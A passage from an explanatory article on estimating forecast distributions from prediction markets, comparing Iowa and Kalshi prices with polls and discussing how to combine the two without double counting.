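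A drifting electorate doesn't explain a constant spread, however. Someone who tracks a moving target may be equally unsure every day about where it is now. But the contracts pay according to the vote on Election Day, and each day that passes leaves less time for opinion to move. Suppose that opinion drifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points per day, and that another 2 points of uncertainty remain until the votes are counted, because polls can be wrong and turnout is hard to predict. The total standard deviation is then

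√(2² + 0.3² × days remaining)

This is 3.6 points with 100 days to go, 2.5 points with 25 days to go, and 2.0 points on the last day.

The same problem arises for any forecaster who updates beliefs consistently. Her variance today equals the variance she expects to have tomorrow plus the variance of tomorrow's change in her mean. If her expected vote share keeps moving, her uncertainty must therefore fall on average, so steady drift makes a constant spread more puzzling. A single campaign can break this pattern, since a surprise may leave everyone less certain than before, and four campaigns are a small sample.

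The spread could stay nearly constant if opinion moved very little compared with the uncertainty that remains until the count. With a drift of 0.1 points per day and 3 points of final uncertainty, the standard deviation would fall only from 3.2 to 3.0 over 100 days. The constant spread could also come from the method, which solves each day's problem from scratch with the same prior, regardless of how many days remain. In an almost even race without interval contracts, the estimate will be about as wide on the last night as it was three months earlier, however much traders have learned. For 2000, and for 2004 before the exchange added the new thresholds, this seems a better explanation than uncertainty that lasted until the count.

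### Markets with more thresholds

Newer markets can make a smoothness prior unnecessary. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) studies contracts on the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates, which Kalshi lists at closely spaced thresholds. On July 22, 2025, the last traded price was $0.40 for a contract that would pay if the upper end of the target range was above 4% after the December meeting, and $0.22 for the contract for above 4.25%. The difference gives an 18% probability that the upper end would be 4.25%. Because the Federal Reserve normally moves the target in quarter-point steps, each subtraction gives the probability of a single outcome without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

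The method still requires some judgment. Diercks and colleagues carry forward old prices when a contract doesn't trade, and they correct prices that would imply negative probabilities, working outward from the most likely outcome. They warn that the most extreme contracts often have stale prices, and that traders may pay extra for contracts that protect them against bad outcomes.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* applies the same subtraction to monthly inflation figures, at seven points between 30 days and one hour before each release. Unlike in the Iowa estimates, the typical standard deviation tends to fall as the release approaches. Diercks and colleagues similarly found that the variance of interest-rate forecasts dropped after inflation releases, and that it dropped most when the figure matched expectations.

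A narrower distribution isn't necessarily a better one. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* compared forecast probabilities of monthly inflation above 0.4% with what happened. One week before release, the lowest third of these probabilities averaged almost exactly zero, yet inflation exceeded 0.4% in 5 of those 25 cases. One hour before release, it exceeded 0.4% in 2 of the 26 cases in the lowest third. The highest third was much more accurate, averaging 61% one hour before release when the actual frequency was 58%. Even without a prior that favors concentration, the recovered distributions gave too little probability to some surprises.

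Such checks are much easier for events that repeat often. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) used Kalshi contracts on temperature ranges for 7,590 combinations of city and day. The typical error of the market's mean forecast fell from 2.44°F in the first hour of trading to 1.88°F the next morning. Estimates of spread from four elections cannot demonstrate such a fall in actual error.

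The spread of an election forecast might also narrow less than that of an inflation forecast as the date approaches, even if traders are just as well informed. Thirty days before an inflation release, part of the month it covers is already over, and by the final week all the prices have been set and only the official figure is unknown. In an election, voters can change their minds until they vote, and an error shared by all the polls may stay hidden until the count.

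But the comparison also uses two different methods, since the Kalshi distributions have no floor. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the Iowa program on only the mean and one of Kalshi's thresholds. If the spread then stopped falling before releases, the method would probably be the cause of the flat spread in the election estimates.

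## Combining market prices with polls

Berg and colleagues use no polling data in the published paper, so their results don't show whether polls would improve the estimates. They mention a poll only once, as an example of data that would lead to a beta distribution. Their method could easily include polls, though, and other researchers have tested how much polls and prices add to each other.

### A prior made from polls

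A forecaster could extend the method by replacing the original general-purpose prior with a distribution derived from polls and keeping the prices as bounds. Berg and colleagues did not do this.

Raw poll figures are unsuitable for this purpose. A random sample of 1,000 voters has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but that measures only how far the sample may differ from the electorate on the day of the interviews. *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets*, a paper from the Iowa exchange's researchers, notes that polls aren't meant to measure uncertainty about the eventual result.

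Erikson and Wlezien found a way to turn polls into forecasts. They collected almost every national poll on presidential races since 1952 and fitted a separate equation for each of the last 200 days of the campaign:

*V* = α + β*P*

Here *P* is the share of the president's party in the latest poll, minus 50, and *V* is its eventual share of the two-party vote, minus 50. "Memoirs of an Indifferent Trader" forecasts each election using only data from earlier ones. In the equations for 2004, β rises from below 0.4 at 200 days before the election to about 0.8 at the end, because early leads tend to fade. With β = 0.4 and α = 0, a candidate at 60% in the polls has an expected share of 54%. In practice α is usually positive, especially in summer, when polls understate support for the president's party. The scatter of past results around each equation gives a standard deviation, which shrinks as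 the election approaches.

*Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts* (Lock and Gelman, 2010) also used past elections to estimate how uncertain polls and other forecasts were. It then combined the polls and forecasts into distributions for the 2008 state and national vote shares.

Suppose such a calculation gives probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₁₀₀ at the 100 points on the paper's grid. The new estimate could be the distribution that satisfies all the price bounds and otherwise stays as close as possible to *q*:

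minimize Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² / *q*ᵢ

Dividing by *q*ᵢ puts a large penalty on adding probability where the polls imply almost none. The problem is still a quadratic program, so the same kind of software could solve it. A winner-takes-all price could create a sudden step at 50%, which a roughness penalty on the differences *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ would smooth out. If *q* already satisfies the bounds, the estimate is *q*.

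For example, suppose the polls imply a normal curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 4 points, while the vote-share bounds are 51.8% and 52.2%. The estimate has a mean of 51.8%, the nearest value that the prices allow, and gives the candidate about a 68% chance of a majority. Adding winner-takes-all bounds of 0.74 and 0.75 moves still more probability above 50%. The prices largely fix the mean and the chance of winning, and the polls affect only how the probability is spread within those limits.

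Combining market prices with polls would help most in a nearly even race without interval contracts, as in 2000. The width of the estimate would then come from past forecasting errors instead of τ and *c*, and would narrow as the election approached.

But when the bounds are less than a cent apart, the polls can hardly move the mean of such an estimate, so it is not a compromise between the polls and the market. A forecaster who wants the polls to move the mean has to loosen the bounds, for instance by treating the vote-share price as a measurement with its own error. Whether that is wise depends on how accurate prices are compared with polls.

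### Are prices more accurate than polls?

In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988–2004 with Iowa vote-share prices. They paired each poll with the closing price on the poll's last day of interviews, before traders could have seen the results. To make polls and prices comparable, they considered only the two major parties and split undecided voters in proportion to each party's support.

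The market price was closer than the polls to the final result 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average errors were 2.65 points for the price and 4.49 for the polls, and in the last five days they were 1.11 and 1.62. Averaging the five latest polls made little difference, so sampling noise can't explain most of the gap.

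Berg, Nelson and Rietz chose raw polls because they wanted their findings to apply to subjects without a long polling history. Forecasters also didn't agree on how to adjust polls, and the raw figures were what the public saw in the news.

Erikson and Wlezien accepted the numbers but objected to comparing prices with raw polls, because a price is a forecast of the Election Day result, whereas a poll records preferences at the time of the interviews. They therefore converted the polls into forecasts and compared these with prices for every day the market was open during roughly the last 200 days of each campaign. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

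| Election | Latest poll, raw | Latest poll, converted | Vote-share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 4.21 | 5.68 |
| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| All | 4.46 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

Converting the polls halved their error and made them slightly more accurate than the market. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged a week of converted polls, the error fell to 1.7 points, and the polls were more accurate than the market in four of the five elections.

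However, much of the polls' advantage comes from 1988 and 1992. Over the three later elections, the average error was 0.91 points for prices and 1.24 for the latest converted poll. In 1992, traders overrated George H. W. Bush until the last days of the campaign. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that traders may have trusted an economic model that had done well before and predicted he would win 56% of the vote. The daily comparisons all come from only five elections.

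Winner-takes-all prices did much worse. On 87% of days from 1992 to 2004, converted polls gave the eventual popular-vote winner a higher probability than the price did. Erikson and Wlezien attribute this to traders who expected more campaign surprises than occurred. If they are right, favorites were underpriced and some of the estimated distributions are too wide.

Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, objected that this comparison was unfair to the markets, because Erikson and Wlezien had corrected the known biases of polls but not those of prices. Rothschild corrected both. For prices, he used a formula that other researchers had fitted to presidential betting markets between 1880 and 2004:

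corrected probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The formula converts a price of $0.50 to a probability of 50% and a price of $0.85 to about 96%, which offsets the tendency to underprice favorites.

Rothschild tested the forecasts on 74 state races in 2008, 50 for president and 24 for the Senate, using prices from the commercial exchange Intrade over the last 130 days of the campaign. Raw prices were slightly less accurate than the poll-based forecasts of Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight. Corrected prices were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight overall, and than Rothschild's simpler poll-based forecast. Their advantage was clearest early in the campaign and in uncertain races. In the Senate races, the differences were not statistically significant.

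These findings don't flatly contradict those of Erikson and Wlezien, who studied national elections on the Iowa exchange, which had a $500 investment limit that Intrade lacked. Rothschild also had many more races, but they all came from a single year in which Democrats won nearly all the close ones. The evidence strongly favors converting raw polls before using them, but it doesn't establish whether converted polls or prices are better in general.

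### What each source adds

The less accurate source can still be worth including if it has information that the other lacks. Erikson and Wlezien tested this with an imaginary bet. A bookmaker sets a line at the vote share that the polls predict, and a gambler bets "over" if the Iowa price is higher and "under" if it is lower. When the line came from the latest poll, the gambler won 58% of the time. When it came from the average of a week's polls, she won only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so most of what the prices added was a correction for noise in single polls.

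The result also varied widely between elections. The price differed from the latest converted poll in the right direction on about a third of days in 1988 and almost four-fifths in 2000. A forecaster who had fitted weights to the 1988 election would have been badly wrong about the 2000 election.

Rothschild's 2008 data supported the opposite conclusion. When he put corrected prices and converted polls into one equation to predict the winner, the prices received much more weight than the polls. In uncertain races, he couldn't rule out that the polls added nothing.

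In *Combining forecasts for elections* (2015), Rothschild later combined polls, Intrade prices and "fundamentals", which include past results, incumbency, presidential approval and income growth. He fitted the weights to 202 state races from 2004 to 2010 and tested the forecast on a new election. For the probability of winning, each source received a third of the weight 130 days before an election. The weight on fundamentals then fell steadily to zero, leaving polls and prices with half each on Election Day.

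Rothschild fixed these weights before the 2012 election and published the forecasts during the campaign. Across 83 presidential and Senate races, polls were more accurate than prices for about a month early on, and less accurate for about 45 days from late summer. The combination wasn't the best forecast every day, but it stayed close to the more accurate source, which is useful because nobody knows during a campaign which source that is.

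For vote shares, by contrast, polls had over 80% of the weight by Election Day and prices had almost none. But Rothschild had to infer vote shares from contracts on who would win, which trade near $1 for any safe candidate, whether she is heading for 55% or 75% of the vote. Iowa's vote-share contracts price the share directly, so this result is no reason to ignore them.

The PollyVote project, run by Andreas Graefe and colleagues, uses a simpler rule, giving each type of forecast equal weight throughout the campaign. Rothschild cites its finding that combining many types of data improves forecasts of the national popular vote, though he criticizes the fixed weights. Equal weights don't account for differences in accuracy, but they don't have to be estimated from a handful of elections. Rothschild rounded his own weights partly to avoid reading too much into limited data.

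Evidence from outside elections also suggests that prices can miss information. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, traders in a market on geopolitical events had to state a probability before each trade. Combining these probabilities with the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. But this was a poll of traders, so it can't show how much a poll of voters would add.

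### Counting the polls twice

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the market forecast is 52% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the poll forecast is 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their errors are independent, the weights are 0.64 for the market and 0.36 for the polls. The combined forecast is 51.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

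But traders read polls. If a polling error has already moved the price, averaging the price with the same polls counts that error twice. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the polls is

(3² − ρ × 3 × 4) / (3² + 4² − 2ρ × 3 × 4) = (9 − 12ρ) / (25 − 24ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, this weight is 0.23, and the combined standard deviation is 2.9, only slightly below the market's 3. At 0.75, the weight is zero. At that correlation, a forecaster who wrongly assumed independence and kept the weight at 0.36 would report a standard deviation of 2.4, but the true figure would be about 3.1, slightly worse than the market alone.

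A correlation of 0.75 arises here if the poll forecast equals the market forecast plus unrelated noise. In that case, traders have already used all the useful information in the polls. At a higher correlation, the best weight on the polls is negative, because the gap between the two forecasts then shows which way the price is likely to be wrong. Few forecasters would trust their estimate of the correlation enough to use a negative weight.

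The errors of the two forecasts are likely to be somewhat correlated even if traders ignore the polls, since a late swing among voters would affect both. The correlation probably also changes during the campaign. Erikson and Wlezien found that vote-share prices differed widely from converted polls more than 90 days before the election but came to agree with them in the last month. This fits Rothschild's finding that combining helped most early in the campaign, when the sources still disagreed.

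Using the prices as firm bounds avoids double counting in the mean, because the polls have almost no effect on it. Loosening the bounds brings back the risk of double counting, and the right amount of loosening depends on the correlation between market and poll errors. That correlation is hard to measure because each presidential election provides only one national error for each method on a given date. State races provide more errors, but when one national polling error affects all fifty states, they provide much less information than fifty independent tests.

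Weights estimated from elections up to 2012 may also be out of date. Rothschild was already warning that response rates to standard polls were plummeting, and a change in the quality of either the polls or the market prices would change the best weights. To check a poll-based version of the Iowa method, a researcher would need to fix the weights using earlier elections, then score the prices, the converted polls and the combination on later ones, at the same number of days before each vote.
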